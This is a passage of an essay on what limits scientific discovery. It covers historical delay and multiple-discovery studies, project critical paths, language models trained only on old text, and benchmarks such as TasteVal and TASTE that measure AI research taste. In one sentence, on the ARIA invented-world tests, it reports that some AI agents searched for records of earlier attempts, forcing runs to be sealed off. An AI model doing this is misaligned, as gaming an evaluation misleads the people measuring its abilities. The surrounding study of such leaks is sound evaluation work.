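Of these events, only the German dismissals changed who was doing the thinking, but they still don't isolate reasoning. When Göttingen dismissed Born, it lost his judgement about which problems were worth attacking, but also his working hours, his knowledge of quantum mechanics, his correspondence with other physicists and his ability to attract students. An equally good reasoner who knew nothing about physics would have needed years to become useful to the department.

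Waldinger estimates that the affected departments lost 9,576 papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980 because of the dismissals, about a third of their output. The dismissed scientists themselves produced only 1,181. Most of the remaining loss must have come through other people, mainly through weaker hiring. A scientist's reputation may attract good recruits as effectively as their ability does, and the data can't separate the two.

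The study also measures only what Germany and Austria lost, and the world's rate of discovery may have changed much less. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, especially in the United States and Britain. Other departments made some of the discoveries that German departments didn't.

We also can't rank the inputs by comparing these studies, because they measure output differently. Waldinger measures a department's output in standard deviations, Baruffaldi and Gaessler report effects on a scientist's papers as percentages, and Nagaraj and colleagues look at papers about particular areas of land. The events also differ in size, and nobody knows how much fire damage would be equivalent to a 43 per cent cut in the price of satellite images.

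The dismissals could have shown how much reasoning contributes to discovery only if each lost physicist had a replacement who had read the same papers, worked the same hours, knew the same people and had the same laboratory, but thought less clearly.

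## Finding what held back past discoveries

No such replacement has ever occurred, but researchers can use dated records of publications, instruments and failed attempts to investigate what held back a discovery. Better reasoning would have led to the discovery sooner if everything else was ready and nobody had the idea, but it would have made much less difference if people had the idea and were waiting for an instrument or a trial.

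### Ideas that came late

The most direct method is to list everything a discovery needed, find out when each item became available, and calculate

delay = date of the discovery − date when the last ingredient became available

A long delay suggests that a lack of thought held the discovery back. Amodei makes an informal version of this calculation when he notes that biologists took 25 years to see the use of the CRISPR system.

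A cleaner case comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. He based this on two groups of published papers, without running an experiment. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that people with Raynaud's have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tighten too readily. The two groups hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had put them together. In a controlled trial with 32 patients, reported three years later by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people who had Raynaud's alone, but not for those whose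 Raynaud's came from another disease.

The findings Swanson connected were all in print, so no instrument or dataset was missing. Better reasoning may not have been missing either. A competent doctor who had both sets of papers could have made the connection, but hardly anyone had both. A faster reader, or more readers, might have done as well as a cleverer one. One success also doesn't show how often the method works. Ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and most of the plausible links between them are presumably false. Nobody could know whether Swanson's idea was true until the trial.

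The main error in delay studies is to leave an ingredient off the list of what a discovery needed. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) argues that physicists could have found special relativity long before 1905, and derives it by reasoning that was available at various stages of the 18th and 19th centuries. Euler, Gauss and Riemann were alive for parts of that period, and it is hard to believe that they lacked the ability, but they had no reason to doubt that time passes at the same rate for everybody. Physicists got one only when they tried to reconcile the theory of electromagnetism with experiments on the speed of light, such as Michelson and Morley's in 1887. Adding that puzzle to the list shortens the delay to 18 years.

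### Discoveries made more than once

Two people often make the same discovery separately at about the same time, which would be unusual if discoveries depended mainly on rare minds. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), among them the calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once the earlier inventions it builds on exist. The spread of mental ability in a population changes little from one century to the next, so in their view it can't explain why an invention arrives when it does.

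That is a good argument about the past, but it doesn't settle what would happen if ability changed. A factor that has stayed constant can't explain differences in timing, even if changing it would have a large effect.

The gap between the first and second discoverer roughly shows how much longer the world would have waited without the first. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs and Albert Einstein both published general foundations for statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) calls their work parallel constructions. Both built on Ludwig Boltzmann's work, and Einstein later wrote that he would not have published his papers if he had known Gibbs's book. The dates suggest that physicists would have lost only a few months without Gibbs, but their closeness was partly an accident. Gibbs had been working on the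 subject since at least 1884, and his book came out in a series for the bicentenary of Yale, his university.

The usual objection to such lists is that they include only discoveries that somebody made. An idea that nobody had, although the ingredients were ready, leaves no record. A simple model gives a sense of how many there might be. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making a certain discovery, and that μ of them make it on average. The chance that exactly k people make it is then

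P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

so there should be 3/μ times as many double discoveries as triple ones. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), counted 179 doubles and 51 triples among 264 cases. That ratio is about 3.5, which makes μ about 0.86, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−0.86), or about 42 per cent. Merton's 17 quadruple discoveries, compared with the triples, give a higher μ and a chance of 26 per cent. The model is crude, since some discoveries are much harder than others and historians notice the ones people quarrelled over. Still, long lists of simultaneous discoveries are compatible with a large number of missed ones. In this model, doubling every scientist's chance would cut the missed share from 42 to about 18 per cent.

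Merton himself didn't think that simultaneous discovery made ability unimportant. He found at least 32 cases in which the physicist Lord Kelvin independently discovered something that others also discovered. None of these discoveries depended on Kelvin, but it took 30 other scientists, several of them famous, to match him. More scientists as able as Kelvin might have made these discoveries sooner.

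Two entries on such a list may also be different discoveries, one of which influenced the other. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) points out that Einstein's formulas of 1905 coincided with those of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, and that German-language summaries of Lorentz's theory were available in Bern before Einstein submitted his paper. But to explain away an awkward experimental result, Lorentz had assumed that moving objects contract, whereas Einstein reached the contraction through different reasoning. Whether a historian records one discovery made twice or two separate discoveries therefore depends on whether they compare the formulas or the explanations.

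The dates of a discovery's ingredients and the number of people who made it are more informative together than separately. If several people make a discovery within a year of one another, decades after its apparent ingredients became available, the list of ingredients probably omits something that arrived just beforehand. If one person makes it after a long delay, with no rival close behind, that is better evidence that a shortage of thought held it back.

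### Tools that made one task enormously better

Some past tools vastly improved one part of research, so they offer a rough preview of what very good machine reasoning might do. Jones, an economist, says that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. That makes the computer about five million times faster, counting only working minutes, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. Jones makes the same point about telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold. He says AlphaFold solved a narrow set of important tasks without speeding up drug design very much.

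Huge multiples like these can mislead in either direction. Before computers, an economist who would have needed forty years to run such a regression asked a different question instead. The computer saved her little time on her old work, and mostly helped by letting her take on questions she could not have attempted before. Similarly, Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said it did a billion years of PhD work in one year. That figure is roughly 200 million proteins multiplied by five years each, but biologists didn't save that much time, because nobody would have paid for most of those doctorates.

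Jones states his conclusion about AlphaFold without measuring it, and it is still early to try. The version that won the prize appeared in 2021, and a new drug commonly takes more than ten years to reach patients. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out with similar proteins whose structures only AlphaFold supplied, much as Williams compared genes that became free in different years. If AlphaFold speeds up later work, research on the second group should catch up with research on the first. AlphaFold's makers trained it on structures that laboratories had deposited in a public database over five decades, so a lack of data had held back part of its success.

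Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept finding and removing bottlenecks. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they mapped it at least five times as fast in those two years as in the first eleven.

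Not all of that was due to better reasoning. The project also bought many new machines, and, as Williams noted, competition from Celera may have sped it up. Its finishing date also depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 per cent of the genome, and researchers filled in the rest in 2022 with machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA.

The genome project and AlphaFold don't really contradict each other. Faster sequencing finished the genome project sooner because sequencing was most of the work. In medicine, sequencing is one task among many. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 some twenty years later, but medicine didn't improve nearly as much. Jones's model predicts this pattern.

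### Timing each step

Researchers can record how long each step of a single project takes and which steps have to wait for others. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Only shortening that chain can make the project finish sooner.

Suppose the antibiotic institute wants to test a new compound in mice. Designing the compound takes four months and making it takes two. Breeding the mice takes nine months and getting the experiment approved takes five, and both can begin on the first day. The test itself takes six months. The longest chain of steps is breeding the mice and then running the test, so the project takes 9 + 6 = 15 months, even if an AI designs the compound in an afternoon.

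| What the institute changes | Months with human design | Months with instant AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 |
| Keeps mice in stock | 12 | 11 |
| Keeps mice in stock and gets approval in advance | 12 | 8 |

The AI saves nothing, one month or four, depending on how the institute has organised everything else.

Real biomedical projects have many such waits. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman says that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Some mouse models give a first result only once the animals are old. In Blekhman's example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, so by Amdahl's law AI could shorten the project by at most 5 per cent.

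His best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory and not from the AI. The table suggests that it depended on both. Without the reorganisation, fast design would have been useless, but a laboratory on standby would also have been idle for months while people designed the next compound. After a result in mice, a drug still needs trials in people, which usually take years.

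In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory advises organisations to find their bottleneck by asking which part of their work already produces more than the next part can absorb. In his invented example, AI agents propose ten thousand materials that might survive an extreme environment. Simulations reduce them to forty, the programme makes six, and there is instrument time to test only two. DeBardeleben accepts that capable agents could also help with choosing and checking, but argues that inference cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

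His example also shows the main error in timing steps, which is to treat every run of the project as equally likely to succeed. Suppose that one in a hundred of the materials works. Measuring two chosen at random gives about a 2 per cent chance of finding a good one. If better reasoning selects materials of which one in four works, the chance rises to 44 per cent, so the project is 22 times as likely to succeed although no step is shorter. This matters a lot in drug development, where about nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials fail. If that fell to eight in ten, each approved drug would need half as many sets of trials, even though the timetable of a successful drug would not change.

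A commenter on Blekhman's essay proposed that when a laboratory tests an AI's top-ranked candidates, it should also test two or three that the AI ranked lower. If the top-ranked candidates succeed no more often than the others over many such tests, the ranking isn't helping.

Differences between whole fields also suggest that testing matters. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, argues that sciences advance fastest when their tests are quick, cheap, accurate and easy to run in parallel. He thinks the source of an idea matters less than whether scientants can test it. But he also writes that how fast scientists solve a problem depends on the quality of their search strategy, which is a matter of reasoning. Early aviation illustrates both points. Spescha cites the French builders who tried one flying machine after another with little systematic research. The Wright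 brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901 and flew two years later, before anyone in France. Their materials were no better than those of the French, but they had thought of a much cheaper test.

### Knowing how the story ends

All of these methods rely on people who already know the answer. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Historians of science have the same difficulty, because once they know which facts mattered, connecting those facts looks easier than it was.

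Discoverers' own accounts can make this worse. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* describes how Einstein, in later life, presented special relativity as a result of conceptual necessity and left out Lorentz's contribution. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* reports that Joseph Sauter, who knew Einstein in Bern, remembered the theory as directly connected with the crisis in electromagnetism and the failure of Michelson's experiment to detect the Earth's motion. Both men were recalling events from many years earlier. If Einstein's account is right, pure thought could have produced relativity much sooner, but if Sauter's is right, the theory had to wait for an experiment.

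Hindsight also makes tests look easier than they were. *If Anyone Builds It* counts eight years between Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight and the eclipse photographs of 1919, and suggests that a faster-thinking civilisation could have tested general relativity sooner by observing the effects of black holes or comparing clocks on satellites. In 1911 nobody had satellites or knew that black holes existed. Astronomers did try the eclipse test before 1919, but better reasoning could not have prevented the rain that spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912 or the outbreak of war that stopped another in Crimea in 1914.

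### Models that have read only old books

Hassabis has asked whether a language model trained on no text from after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Unlike a historian, such a model would have no prior knowledge of the theory. If it could make the discovery, then the work published by 1911 already contained enough information, and what was missing was the reasoning.

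Several groups have now built models for tests of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They report more modest results. After seeing examples of programs in the modern language Python, Talkie wrote a few correct ones, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

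Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closer to Hassabis's question. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on physics books. He then rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on his physics test, and a later one did better. Neither Hla nor Talkie's makers have reported a model that worked out relativity.

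Even a higher score would be hard to interpret, because the test gives the model a large hint. Someone who knows the next thirty years of physics chose the puzzles for GPT-1900. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories, although Kelvin picked out two of the right ones in a lecture that year.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. Hla writes in another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, so he trained a stricter one. Some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM,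 to journals that had started before 1913. The catalogue listed every volume under the year of the first volume, so the model was trained on text about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Knowledge can also leak in after a model has been trained on the old text. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 was trained to answer questions using replies from modern language models.

To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues described historical events to eight versions of five families of models and asked what had happened and when. Talkie's conversational version gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. But its makers had already found that it knew about the United Nations. A list of famous events is also poorly suited to detecting the leak that matters most here. One page from a later physics textbook would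 be enough to spoil the relativity test without changing the model's score on wars and elections.

A more basic problem is that these models are weak. On the harder half of a set of school science questions, most of them with four possible answers, TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent right and Talkie 35.6 per cent, where guessing would get about 25 per cent. Luo and colleagues see some reasoning ability in TypewriterLM's score, but a model at this level would fail to find relativity even if the books of 1911 contained everything it needed. Failure so far is therefore almost no evidence about what held back the discovery, though a success would be informative. Levine and colleagues think they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far weaker than the models of 2026.

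With stronger models, researchers could move the training cutoff to find out what missing knowledge held a discovery back. Hla has trained a companion model, GPT-1905, whose training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity. If GPT-1905 could find relativity and GPT-1900 couldn't, the discovery may have depended on something published in those five years. But GPT-1905 was also trained on almost twice as much text, so a fair comparison would train both models on the same amount.

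### Recent cutoffs and invented worlds

Researchers can use much stronger models if they choose a recent cutoff and ask for discoveries made after it. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assembled 17,000 cases from eight fields. In each case, a model reads the papers that a later paper built on and has to predict the later paper's main insight. This resembles Swanson's discovery, except that the model is given the right papers and doesn't have to find them.

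Memory seems to inflate scores on such tests. In *InquiTree* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks taken from 30 published papers, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers that appeared after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. But the newer papers may have been harder. Researchers could check by giving the same paper to models with training cutoffs before and after its publication.

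*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models with 2024 cutoffs could identify materials that first appeared in a public database between November 2024 and September 2025. Given a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and an outline of a crystal structure, the models had to name the exact material. They recovered more materials when more of their training examples came from combinations of elements that occurred only once. Letting one of the models reason for longer also raised its success rate, but versions with the better training data kept their lead, so extra reasoning did not make up for poorer data, at least on this task.

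The test has limitations. It counts a different material with the right properties as a failure, and a material that was new to the database could have appeared in an older paper. The second stage of training also used reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model that may have been trained on the answers. However, the effect of the training data had already appeared after the first stage, which didn't use that reasoning.

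Researchers can rule out memory altogether by testing AI in virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of the British research funder ARIA built five such worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. AI agents had up to 24 hours to find the rules with simulated instruments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of causal relationships, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. These figures come from the best of three attempts, so a typical attempt would do worse. Some agents in early runs looked for records of previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha had to seal each run off from the others to prevent leaks.

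*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes using invented worlds together with tests like Hassabis's to find out what limits physics today. If AI systems can discover simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover old theories without leaks, but still produce no comparable advances in real physics, there may be no simple, testable theories left to find. But an invented world with five rules is also much easier than the real one, because its designers made sure the instruments provided are good enough to find the rules.

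## Experiments that change only the reasoner

With AI models, unlike with people, a tester can swap one reasoner for another while keeping the data, tools and budget the same, and can repeat the experiment as many times as the money allows. In Rowstron and Chadha's invented worlds, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same instruments and time limit, so the instruments and time limit can't explain why one model found more rules.

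### A researcher that never writes code

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for AI research in *TasteVal*, to measure experimental research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and reading their results. Their eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as choosing the text that a language model learns from or making a model resist attacks. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on the answers, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The web text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in all nine languages.

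The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the programs, runs them and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is the Researcher. It may not fill in gaps in a description or suggest what to try next, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. Without this division, a model might score higher simply because it makes fewer programming mistakes. The arrangement doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did both jobs itself.

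Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and has to finish within 120 hours. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think while the chip is idle without using any of them up. Experiments run one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and gave each model six attempts at each task.

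They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same Coder and budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This favors the experts, because each model's result is an average over its attempts. On the other hand, the experts had to get used to instructing the Coder. An automatic check rejected about one in nine of the experiments proposed in their best attempts, usually because the description was too vague. Rejected experiments used no computing time, and rejections became rarer as the experts gained practice.

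### Calculating the compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a given result costs. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so they compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach that score / model's chip hours to reach it

The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert passes that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 3 of their 40 hours to match it.

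Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks with the geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another counts as the expert's equal.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in release date. They then convert the result into expert units, using that reference's own comparison with the experts. Comparing every model directly with the experts would make very weak models look alike, because none of them reaches even the experts' first score, and would give a model no credit for how far it goes beyond the experts' best score.

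The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's efficiency relative to the experts often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's cost $9,123.

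Opus 5.5's central estimate exceeds the doubling that the strong claim requires, even though the comparison is with the best of several experts rather than a typical researcher. But the true figure could easily be below 2, and it covers only computing time on problems someone else chose. These problems also suit a fast experimenter, since scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes.

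### Hours saved or results achieved

Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each final result, regardless of how much computing the Researcher had needed to reach it. A deliberately weak solution scores 0, and the best expert's solution scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.92 |
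| Claude Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration. If current trends continued for another year, the compute multiplier would rise 16-fold and the final score about 1.8-fold.

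Both trends come from the same attempts at the same tasks. They differ because each extra hour of computing improves the result less than the hour before. Suppose that, near the expert's level, doubling the computing time raises the score by 10 per cent. A model that reaches each score in half the computing time the expert needs then has a compute multiplier of 2, but its final score is only 10 per cent higher than the expert's. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose by about 60 per cent.

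The acceleration may also be partly due to the experts improving more slowly as they work. A weak model finishes at a score that the experts pass in their first few hours, when their scores are rising quickly, so even a clear gain corresponds to only a few more hours of expert work. Near the end of the experts' attempts, a small gain corresponds to many hours. But newer models have also become better at using the later hours. After the first 30 hours, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts still found an improvement, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

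METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these measures as two ways of reading the same curve of score against spending. A tester can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix the score and compare spending. Reporting the score is enough if it hardly depends on spending, but if it keeps rising as spending increases, a comparison at one budget can mislead. Comparing spending gives no finite answer when one of the models could never reach the chosen score. METR sees some evidence that new models typically reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

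A third measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which people become better value than AI. METR introduced it in July 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn compared costs on four tasks and found no such budget for Opus 5.5, which outperformed the experts for less money throughout the range they observed.

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. The antibiotic institute should use the compute multiplier if it needs a compound of a certain strength as soon as possible, and the final score if it has a fixed budget and wants the strongest compound it can get. A forecaster who assumes that research taste doubles every three months will predict much faster AI progress than one who assumes it doubles every fifteen.

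### What the better models did

The models in TasteVal did well by making good use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by originality. None of these submissions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts were no more inventive, as 20 per cent of their submissions followed an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined published methods, and 8 per cent modified a published method. TasteVal is therefore weak evidence about the rare, original discoveries that Amodei credits with most of the progress in biology.

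The best experts still had one clear advantage. They first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Scientists also seldom have a quick, reliable score for their work. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher didn't know how its work would be scored and saw no scores along the way. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. We also don't know whether people would cope better, because no expert tried the harder versions.

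Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thought can partly replace experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. To test how well models predict results, Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 completed experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple rule, which always predicts that the score won't change, and the smallest errors possible given that results vary by chance. Researchers learn most from the results that are hardest to predict, so this doesn't mean they could skip half of their experiments.

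### Newer models also know more

TasteVal keeps the tools the same but not the knowledge. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.5, so its training data probably covers more ways to train a model, and most of the better submissions combined published methods. All the Researchers could search the web, which narrows the difference, but someone who has already read the right paper knows what to search for. So if a newer model does better than an older one, part of the gain may come from knowledge, as it did when Uzunoglu and colleagues improved their models' training data.

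One way around this is to compare models built on the same base. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 did better on discovery problems, and reasoning models in general had an advantage in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. But developers train such models separately after building the shared base, and that training may add knowledge as well as reasoning skill.

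A cleaner experiment uses a single model and changes only how long it reasons. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which influences how much text the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The model's stored knowledge is the same at every setting.

Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to TasteVal, includes a comparison of this kind. It tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in that field scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Random guessing would get half of them right.

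Claude Fable 5's judgements matched the researchers' on 48 per cent of the pairs at low effort and on 60 per cent at maximum effort. In a harder version, which required scoring each proposal without seeing the other, agreement rose from 46 to 58 per cent. Since Fable 5 had the same knowledge at both settings, the extra thinking probably explains the improvement. But 12 percentage points is only about 11 pairs. Baig and colleagues also varied the effort of four other models, and none of them improved in both versions. With five models and a small benchmark, one may improve by luck.

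### When experts decide what is right

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so nobody knows which would have led to a discovery. The benchmark relies on researchers' preferences instead. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgements in which the researchers felt strongly confident. This figure compares researchers from different pairs, so the rise wasn't just due to partners persuading each other. Baig and colleagues then kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimate that experts agree with the final benchmark 77 per cent of the time.

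These filters make the answers more reliable, but they also remove the close calls, where good judgement might matter most. A benchmark of this kind also can't show whether a model has become better than the experts, because a model that correctly rated a proposal as promising when they all disliked it would lose a mark. The open-ended claim is about reasoning beyond the best human level, so experiments need to test that reasoning against results.

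A model can also raise its score by learning what the judges like. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts such as checking which techniques a particular researcher favoured. That might help a model predict the researcher's choice without helping it predict which project would succeed.

Still, expert opinion can cover a part of research that TasteVal leaves out. TasteVal gives everyone the problem and measures how well they solve it, whereas TASTE is about which problem and approach deserve the effort. Experts can give their opinion on that in an afternoon, while the real answer could take years to emerge.

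### More thinking with the same experiments

In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) varied an AI agent's reasoning effort in a simulated physics laboratory, where they knew the right answers exactly. The agent heats a plate of unknown material and has to work out its properties, such as how well it conducts heat. For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. It starts with the results of one experiment, can design up to four more, and has a computer model of the plate to fit to the data. In the hardest tasks, the computer model leaves out something real, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so it can seem to fit the data very well and still give the wrong answer.

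At its default setting, Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the true value in 62 per cent of cases on these tasks. At its second-highest setting, with the same limit of four new experiments, they did so in 97 per cent. Opus wrote about 47,000 tokens per task at that setting, compared with 3,500 at the default. Weston and colleagues' main test, which they registered before running it, compared the default with the highest setting and gave a similar result. The size of the gain again depends on the measure. On their main score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, Opus did 28 times better at its second-highest setting than at its default.

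The extra thinking seems to have helped Opus more with interpreting data than with designing experiments. It identified the missing physics in 35 per cent of attempts at default effort and in 92 per cent at the second-highest setting. At maximum effort, it almost always based its answer on a single dataset instead of mixing good data with bad. But it seldom heated the plate gently, even though gentle heating is often a good way to get data the faulty computer model can handle.

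To test whether Opus only needed to be told that trick, Weston and colleagues described the general strategy in its instructions and left its effort at the default. Its estimates came closer to the truth, but its ranges contained the true value only 4 percentage points more often. A paragraph of advice therefore couldn't provide most of the benefit of the extra thinking.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried the same approach on real experiments in AI research. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum effort, from 0.58 to 1.29, while its final score rose by about a fifth. The same upward pattern appeared across all the settings on six tasks. In another variant, Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It was then 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary maximum effort, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with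 no gain. The model began to write down numerical predictions before its experiments and to set conditions for stopping them early. It also searched the literature much more widely, so it had more information in addition to doing more reasoning.

### Longer thinking and better thinking

A higher effort setting gives a model more time to think without making it more capable, and extra time can have quite different effects from extra capability. GPT-6 Astra got 94 per cent of its ranges right in Weston and colleagues' hardest tasks with only 3,300 tokens per task, partly because it designed gentle experiments from the start. Opus 5.5 needed about 14 times as many tokens to do as well.

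More time may also be useless to a weak reasoner. Google's Gemma 4 wrote about ten times as many tokens with its thinking mode on and did no better. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, yet its ranges contained the true value in only 38 per cent of cases. A test that varied only such a model's reasoning effort would show no benefit from more reasoning, even though a better model solves most of the tasks with the same experiments available.

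Extra thinking can even reduce accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models 200 questions about physical experiments shown in images. At high effort, the accuracy of a model called Sol rose from 59.5 to 74 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 15.5 to 8 per cent. The drop may occur because a model that examines more details of an image also misreads more of them, and then reasons from those mistakes.

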